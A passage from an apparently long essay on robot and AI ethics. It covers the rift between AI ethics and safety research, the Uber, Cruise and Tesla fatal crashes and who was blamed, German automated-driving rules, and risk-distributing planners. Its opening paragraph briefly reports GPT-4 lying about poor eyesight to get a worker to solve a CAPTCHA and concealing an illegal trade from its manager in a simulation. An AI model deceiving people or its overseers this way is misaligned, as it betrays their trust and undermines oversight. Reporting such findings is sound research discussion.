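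By 2024 Häggström wanted to abandon the terminology, because it made no sense to call something long-term if many experts expected it within the decade. Another reason to abandon it, which has become stronger since then, is that AI safety researchers now spend much of their time on models that people already use. Two of Häggström's examples involve GPT-4, a commercial product. In one test it pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In a simulated trading firm it acted on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. Researchers also try to break models' safeguards and to work out what is happening inside the models. They do this partly because they think small deceptions may be early signs of large ones, but customers have reason to care about the small ones too.

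Under the old labels, such tests would be long-term research and the Moral Machine would be near-term. Yet Brooks doesn't expect any car to apply a solution to the trolley problem in a crash before 2050. Some present harms may also last a very long time. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality.

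### How separate the fields are, and whether they compete

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI to work on safety in 2022, and said he had only recently learned that AI ethics and AI safety were different things and that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who quotes this, expected equal hostility on both sides but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Resentment grew after two open letters in 2023, one calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments and one comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, describe some AI ethicists as "outraged" by the attention. The editors of *Nature* also called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply to the critics.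 Häggström is a partisan, and the asymmetry he found may arise because people who believe that others are taking their share of attention have more reason to complain than the people who are getting it.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by studying who co-writes papers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

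In 83.1% of the collaborations, both authors came from the same field. Roytburg and Miller also report this share separately for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). These figures imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. If the same people had chosen their partners without regard to field, about 49 of the 100 would have been between one of each.

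The separation is real, but the 83.1% may exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller classed just over half of the 4,564 authors as mixed because they had used keywords from both fields. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration belongs to one of those three types, which suggests that the count either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one field. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from how co-authorship networks are generally structured.

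We can also learn little about robot ethics from the study. None of the twelve conferences is about robotics, and the sample excludes the philosophy, law and transport journals that published much of the debate on drones and cars. Sparrow, Sharkey, Asaro and Goodall wrote their best-known papers alone, and a map of co-authors can't show whose ideas they used in those papers.

Two fields can be separate without harming each other. In three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style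 of *The New York Times* so that they all sounded alike.

On a five-point scale, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

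On LessWrong, a forum where many existential-risk researchers write, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding and noted that Hoes had announced it with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom". She evidently didn't want to help that side, which makes the result a little more credible. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. The critics' complaint is largely about research money, journalists' time and politicians' agendas, and a survey of readers can't settle that. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald that addresses the complaint more directly. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the 2023 letters and found that most had risen. But ChatGPT had already drawn more attention to AI in general, so the letters may have played no part in the increase.

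Talk of extinction may also do little to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to get people to campaign on AI, tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting movement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

These findings need some care when applied to robot ethics. Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and lost jobs as immediate harms, and someone who stays worried about those might still lose interest in crash investigation. The association with doomsday may also be more damaging for robots than for biased software, because people picture robots when they think of doomsday. In 2009 a journalist phoned Winfield about a scientific meeting on robot ethics, and they agreed that it was a rather dull story about scientists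 behaving responsibly, but the newspaper's headline that Sunday was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots".

Robot ethics depends less on the money and public bodies that AI ethicists and safety researchers compete for. Road-safety agencies investigate crashes regardless of concern about superintelligence, and armies have their own lawyers. The two fields have also found measures that they can support for different reasons, and *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such measures as a basis for AI policy in general. In February 2025 Winfield attended the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, where Geoffrey Hinton, who considers AI a threat to humanity's survival, gave one of the main talks. The conference ended with a call for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which Winfield had lobbied for. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute,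 best known for its concern with existential risk, had published an open letter against autonomous weapons that many roboticists signed.

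## Fatal crashes and the people held responsible (2018–2026)

One of the best-documented crashes that robot ethicists can learn from killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was 49 and pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night when a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph. It was the first fatal collision involving a fully automated car. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency.

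The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency's investigators could follow the software's decisions to a tenth of a second because the car had recorded them. The *Roboethics Roadmap* had called for robots to keep such records.

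### Six seconds in Tempe

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
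| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The wrong labels mattered so much because the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. As a result, it never calculated that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

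At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", before any braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Its engineers worried that the car would misjudge a hazard and brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

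After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash completely. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. This rule is hard to defend on any view of ethics because it treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 10 mph. Goodall's formula, which weighs each outcome by its severity, would have favoured braking.

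The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and was running both systems together.

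### The safety driver and her employer

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

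But people are bad at this job. Decades of research have found that operators watch an automated system less closely as it becomes more reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. In 2009, Murphy and Woods had warned roboticists about abrupt handovers, yet the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both tasks to one person, which made the job harder but let Uber run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have suggested that the problem was common. NTSB investigators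 found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked a neighbouring county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and returned the case for further review.

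Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that after Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Both statements are fair, but Uber faced no criminal charges.

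The NTSB's wording probably didn't help Vasquez. The board doesn't assign blame, but it has to name a "probable cause", and it named her failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The human factors website Visual Expert says this conclusion "directly contradicted their own analysis" of how badly people supervise automation. That slightly overstates the problem, since the board also found that an attentive driver had enough time to react. But if the job predictably makes drivers inattentive, it seems odd to treat its design as less of a cause than the inattention.

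The Tempe crash is a poor example of the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would take Herzberg for a vehicle and then a bicycle, but everyone involved knew that it would sometimes make mistakes. People decided to discard the tracking history, delay braking, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second employee. The case shows that a machine's makers can be responsible for failing to prepare for errors even when they couldn't have predicted the specific ones. It doesn't refute Sparrow, who had limited his argument to machines that form their own goals.

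The harder problem in Tempe was that many people had contributed to the crash. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* discusses the views of two philosophers, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. Danaher argues that people want someone to blame and punish, and a robot is not a suitable target. Nyholm replies, in effect, that the humans who start, supervise and manage the machine are responsible. In Tempe, that description fits Vasquez, who supervised the car, and the managers who decided how she would supervise it. Nyholm's answer rules out the car but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

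### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a crash, protecting the technology and the people behind it. This happens when the person nearest to the failure takes most of the responsibility for what the system did, despite having had only limited control over it.

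Her main cases predate self-driving cars. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault for weeks. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. American reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Regulators counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, a standard under which a failed handover could only be the pilot's fault.

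Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and raised the possibility of charges against Vasquez. Elish wrote before the prosecutors had decided, and she was right about who would be blamed.

The case also exposes a weakness in Elish's idea. Unlike a pilot struggling with contradictory alarms, Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake pedal and a rule against using her phone. If she was watching a show, some of the blame belongs to her, and calling her a crumple zone could hide that. Elish doesn't claim that operators are innocent, and she says the term means more than "scapegoat". But she gives no method for deciding how much blame is too much, so two people could accept her concept and still disagree about whether Vasquez's sentence was fair.

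She also acknowledges that some accidents don't fit the pattern. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she suspects one influences the other.

Experiments support what she says about perceptions. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people descriptions of crashes and found that they blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises another study, in which respondents judged cases where a person and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake. Respondents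 were more likely to blame the person, whichever was the main driver. Before there were any such cases, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubted that it was legitimate to blame users for failing to intervene if they never had a real chance to.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applied Elish's idea to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot and who takes the blame when she misses its bad advice.

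### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no safety driver who could be blamed. It hit her too, which Cruise described as unavoidable. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic, which is often sensible after a minor collision but dangerous with a person under the car. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph, according to InsideEVs.

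Cruise's managers met regulators the next day and planned to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in most of the meetings. Cruise never told them that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel described in Fortune (2024). Some employees already knew about the dragging but hadn't told the colleagues who were briefing regulators, who discovered it while watching the video, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company also showed journalists an incomplete video because it was determined to establish that the other driver had caused the accident.

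That was true of the first impact, but it left out what Cruise's own car did next. With nobody driving the Cruise car, the nearest person to blame was the driver of another car. Elish had noticed something similar in Google's early reports on its test cars, which blamed nearly every collision on other people's driving.

Cruise faced much more serious consequences than Uber. California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October (Luu, notes on the investigation). Cruise stopped driverless rides everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, in addition to those by road-safety and state regulators. The managers seem to have lost their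 jobs largely because of how they handled the aftermath.

Most of what outsiders know about those meetings comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noticed that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. The report is therefore good evidence against Cruise's managers, who were paying for it, but weak evidence that nobody above them was involved.

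### The verdict against Tesla

The third case involved a driver-assistance system, which was not meant to drive the car without supervision. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

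Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so under SAE International's scheme McGee was the driver throughout. On 1 August 2025 a jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible. The damages were $42.6 million compensatory and $200 million punitive, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). It argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected its arguments and upheld the verdict in February 2026.

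Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when its supporters filed briefs. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that aren't standard in the industry.

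Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more simply that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible enough is a real legal question. The driver's larger share of the blame doesn't settle much, because a company can still deserve punishment for encouraging him to trust the car too much.

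If the verdict is upheld, it will be the best evidence here against the idea that the nearest human always takes the blame. The driver admitted he was looking for his phone, but the jurors still assigned a third of the responsibility to the company. However, they were dividing compensation, which is easier to split than a prison sentence, whereas prosecutors in Tempe had to decide whether particular parties had committed a crime.

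### What the crash dilemmas missed

None of these crashes involved a choice about whom to hit. Herzberg was the only person in the Volvo's way, and braking was the obvious response. The San Francisco collision was a little like a crash dilemma at first, because a person was suddenly in front of a car that perhaps couldn't stop. But the car dragged the person later, when it only had to stay where it was. McGee needed to be looking at the road while his car was moving.

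The engineer Andrew Chatham said that a car facing a trolley problem had usually made a mistake a few seconds earlier. His description fits the Tempe crash, but the mistakes there also went back months, to decisions about staffing and brakes that no survey of imaginary crashes would have covered. The literature on dilemmas was even less useful to Cruise's managers, whose worst decision was about what to tell regulators.

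Yet Lin and Goodall were right that programmers make some life-and-death decisions long before a crash. Uber's one-second delay reduced needless emergency stops but slowed its cars' reaction to real emergencies. The concern about needless stops was reasonable, since other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe. But Uber accepted the slower reaction on behalf of pedestrians who knew nothing about it, and relied on one poorly supervised employee to compensate.

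Self-driving cars now often have no employee behind the wheel. In January 2026, federal road-safety officials began examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB (2026) is also investigating the crash.

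## From ethical rules to driving software and traffic law (2017–2026)

Arizona's lax supervision had left Uber to decide how long its cars should wait before braking hard. Germany was already trying to set public rules for such decisions. Fourteen experts appointed by its transport minister began meeting in September 2016, and nine months later they published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Parliament put parts of them into law in 2021. Meanwhile, engineers in Munich worked on software to determine how much risk each road user has to bear.

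### The German commission's 20 rules

A former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, chaired the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and the president of a motoring club. The two members from carmakers were Volkswagen's head of research and development and the Daimler board member responsible for legal affairs. Although manufacturers helped to write the rules, Rules 10 and 11 shift accountability from drivers towards manufacturers and operators, and oblige them to keep improving cars already delivered.

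Most of the rules cover matters other than crashes. Under these rules, regulators should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Cars should drive defensively enough that dilemmas don't arise, and should almost never need to hand control back to a driver abruptly. Owners and users should decide who gets the data from their cars. A law that required everyone to use fully automated vehicles would be ethically questionable.

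Rules 7 to 9 deal with harm that a car can't avoid. Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Under rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise it in advance. The commission pointed out that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges the driver's culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, but a programmer has to decide what the car will do before they arise.

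Rule 9 has four parts:

- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries, because a program that reduces injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of three. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy that lowers everybody's chance of injury, adopted before anyone knows who will be in the road, from a decision to steer at a particular cyclist to save three pedestrians. Only the second singles out a victim. But a car that follows the policy may still steer at that cyclist, so the distinction probably matters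 more for the software's legal defense than for the person the car hits.

### What the 2021 law kept

The cabinet adopted an action plan to carry out the commission's results, as Traffic Technology Today reported. Four years later, the federal government sent parliament a bill to allow Level 4 vehicles in approved areas (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The bill's requirements for the accident-avoidance system closely follow some of the commission's rules and leave out others.

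| Subject | Commission's rules (2017) | Government's bill (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | Prevent accidents wherever practically possible | Design the system to avoid and reduce harm |
| People and property | Accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury | Consider what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority |
| Personal features | No distinction by age, gender or constitution | No further weighting by personal features when lives are at risk either way |
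| Numbers of victims | No offsetting, though general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule |
| People not involved | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice them | No rule for crashes, but the car must refuse a remote supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger them |
| Emergencies | Reach a safe condition without human help | Reach a "minimal-risk condition" without human help |

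The Act that parliament passed contains the three requirements about harm, human life and personal features, which Hölzer (2025) sets out in *Enter Technico*, an article on dilemmas and vehicle policy. The Act's resemblance to the commission's advice, together with the cabinet's plan, makes it likely that the commission influenced the law, a better result than most ethical advice in robotics has had.

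The omission matters when a car could avoid five people by swerving into one. Rule 9 gives that one person some protection, even if its wording is ambiguous. The Act requires the system to reduce harm but does not address offsetting, so a manufacturer could read it as permitting or even requiring the swerve.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. The ban on weighting by personal features therefore has little effect on manufacturers today. Unequal treatment is more likely to come from the sensors and the training data. Children are harder to detect because they are small, and detectors perform worse on groups underrepresented in their training images. To correct this, engineers have to label people by category and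 test the results for each category, so a car that treats children equally may need software that can recognise them as children. The Act forbids software to rank a child below an adult in a crash, but that ban doesn't cover software that detects the child half a second later than it would an adult.

Few vehicles have had to obey the Act so far. In May 2026 the German parliament's research service reported that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the market in significant numbers (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026)). Mercedes-Benz and BMW had won approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Many German cities were testing Level 4 public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch driverless taxis that year.

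The law also keeps Germany's rule that a vehicle's keeper is liable for the harm it does, whoever was at fault. Someone hit by a driverless shuttle can therefore claim compensation without first proving which engineer made a mistake. This closes the responsibility gap for compensation but not for blame. According to the research service, the biggest unsettled question is how insurers and manufacturers will split the bill.

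### The European recommendations

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations. The group included Jean-François Bonnefon, who had run the surveys on cars that sacrifice their passengers, and the philosopher John Danaher. The group treated a crash dilemma as an extreme case of how cars constantly divide risk among the people around them. It also recommended giving pedestrians and cyclists protection similar to other road users', auditing algorithms, protecting privacy, and making clear who has to explain and pay for a crash.

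Some of this overlaps with binding law. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids weighting by personal characteristics, much as the German Act does. The ban is at least as likely to come from that Act as from the group's advice. The regulation also forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of those outside, which would rule out "save the one in the car" as a general policy. This is the closest the regulation comes to the group's advice on vulnerable road users, and it includes no formula for dividing risk. As of May 2026, manufacturers could get EU-wide approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

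### A planner that divides risk

Risk distribution is how a vehicle's ordinary manoeuvres divide the chance of injury among road users. When a car overtakes a cyclist, moving further left makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Human drivers make this trade-off without thinking about it, but a programmer has to specify it in numbers.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, did so in a working program and released the code. The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, estimates how each would affect every road user, picks the path with the best score, follows it for one time step and starts again.

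As in Goodall's formula, each person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. A neural network supplies the probability. It predicts where each road user is most likely to go and how uncertain that prediction is, and the planner calculates the chance that the two shapes will overlap. The harm, H, runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury. To estimate it, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted curves to US crash records, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The main input is the sudden change of speed that each party suffers:

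Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,900 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. That difference is most of the reason for giving cyclists special concern, and the planner calculates it from physics without a rule that favours them.

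The harm model leaves out age, gender and health, in line with the German rules. This makes it less accurate on purpose, since the same impact is more dangerous for an eighty-year-old than for a twenty-year-old.

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the paths by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above that limit only if none stays below it, so it might wait behind a cyclist instead of squeezing past. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't set the limit themselves, as they thought society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. They noted that a car that accepted no risk would never move.

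For paths within the limit, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise it considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, which a utilitarian would minimise. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it is zero when everyone bears the same risk. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It is the planner's version of a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. Somebody has to choose the weights, w.

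J_R reduces the weight the planner gives to risks to people who are responsible for the danger. If the other person could not lawfully have reached the place where a collision could happen, the planner treats that person as partly responsible and counts the risk to him for less. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, according to its mass, and some to a driver who had room to avoid the collision, as in a rear-end crash.

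This is the most contentious of the principles. Many people share the intuition behind it. According to Hölzer, 53.1% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's survey preferred to spare those who obeyed the rules, even when given the option of treating everyone equally. But a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, an example Geisslinger and colleagues mention themselves. And because the planner ignores age, it would apply the same discount to a six-year-old who runs into the road as to an adult.

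The formula also seems to contain a slip. Geisslinger and colleagues promise that the planner will never increase the risk to a responsible person for its own sake. But they divide J_B by the number of road users and don't divide J_R. With two road users, J_B counts half of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility score of 0.6, J_R subtracts more of that person's risk than J_B adds, so the two terms together reward the planner for increasing that person's risk. Dividing J_R by the same number would fix this.

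### A cyclist and a passenger

Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres, and any collision would cause injuries of the same severity. Manoeuvre A gives a cyclist a 4% chance of injury and the car's passenger none. Manoeuvre B gives each of them a 2.5% chance. Real manoeuvres carry far smaller risks, but the arithmetic is the same.

| | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 4% | 2.5% | |
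| Passenger's risk | 0% | 2.5% | |
| Total risk | 4% | 5% | A |
| Highest individual risk | 4% | 2.5% | B |
| Difference between the two | 4 points | 0 points | B |

Over a million such manoeuvres, A would injure 40,000 people, all of them cyclists, while B would injure 50,000, half of them cyclists and half passengers. The argument for B is that passengers, who chose the ride and benefit from it, should share the burden with cyclists, but this would mean injuring 10,000 more people.

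The planner's own version of the worst-off principle is based on the severity of the worst injury and ignores its probability, so it rates A and B equally. The choice then depends on the weights for total risk and equality. If we leave out the common severity, A's penalty is 0.02·w_B + 0.04·w_E and B's is 0.025·w_B. The planner therefore chooses B whenever the weight on equality is more than one eighth of the weight on total risk.

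A large weight on equality causes a different problem. A manoeuvre C could leave the cyclist's risk at 4% and raise the passenger's to 4%, which removes the inequality but benefits nobody. Its cost is 0.04·w_B, so the planner would prefer C to A if the weight on equality were more than half the weight on total risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it applies to the planner at the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their tests. If the weight on equality were between one eighth and one half of the weight on total risk, the planner would choose B over A and still reject C. That range applies only to these numbers, but it shows that the weights need as much scrutiny as the principles.

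### How the planner performed, and what critics said

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" version that protected only its own occupants and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared the 100 highest risks from each. The ethical planner exposed its occupants to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though these two groups still faced the highest risks.

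This is encouraging, but the researchers measured success largely by the modelled risk that the planner was designed to minimise. When they measured the harm in simulated collisions instead, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same harm to other road users. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of collisions. The simulated traffic also never reacted to the car, so they had to leave the responsibility principle out of the tests.

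Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, replied that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can conflict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise this objection and add one of their own. The cyclist example shows that the principles conflict. That alone is no reason to reject them, since most people's moral principles conflict too. But adding them up with weights assumes that enough of one can always make up for a lack of another, which someone who believes in rights would deny.

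Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger's planner assesses danger only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have correctly calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. They say the planner also ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. That criticism is unfair, because the planner's harm model gives the cyclist and the car different values, but they are right that it ignores differences in what each party knows.

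They built a planner that estimates how well others can predict the car, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. When it weighed everyone's risk, the car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a selfish version did, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that considered only other people did worst overall, because it put its own occupants in considerable danger without making others consistently safer. The planner also merged confidently when others could predict the car, and held back when they couldn't. Once again the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were. The results show that a small increase in the car's own risk can reduce others' risk by more in such a model, but they don't show how large the benefit would be on a road.

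### Fixed rules instead of weights

Companies have been more comfortable with rules that a car either keeps or breaks. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, proposed in 2017. RSS turns principles of good driving into formulas. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It should yield to a driver who won't give way, even when it has priority, and take care where visibility is limited. It should also avoid a crash if it can without causing another.

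For following another car, the minimum safe distance is:

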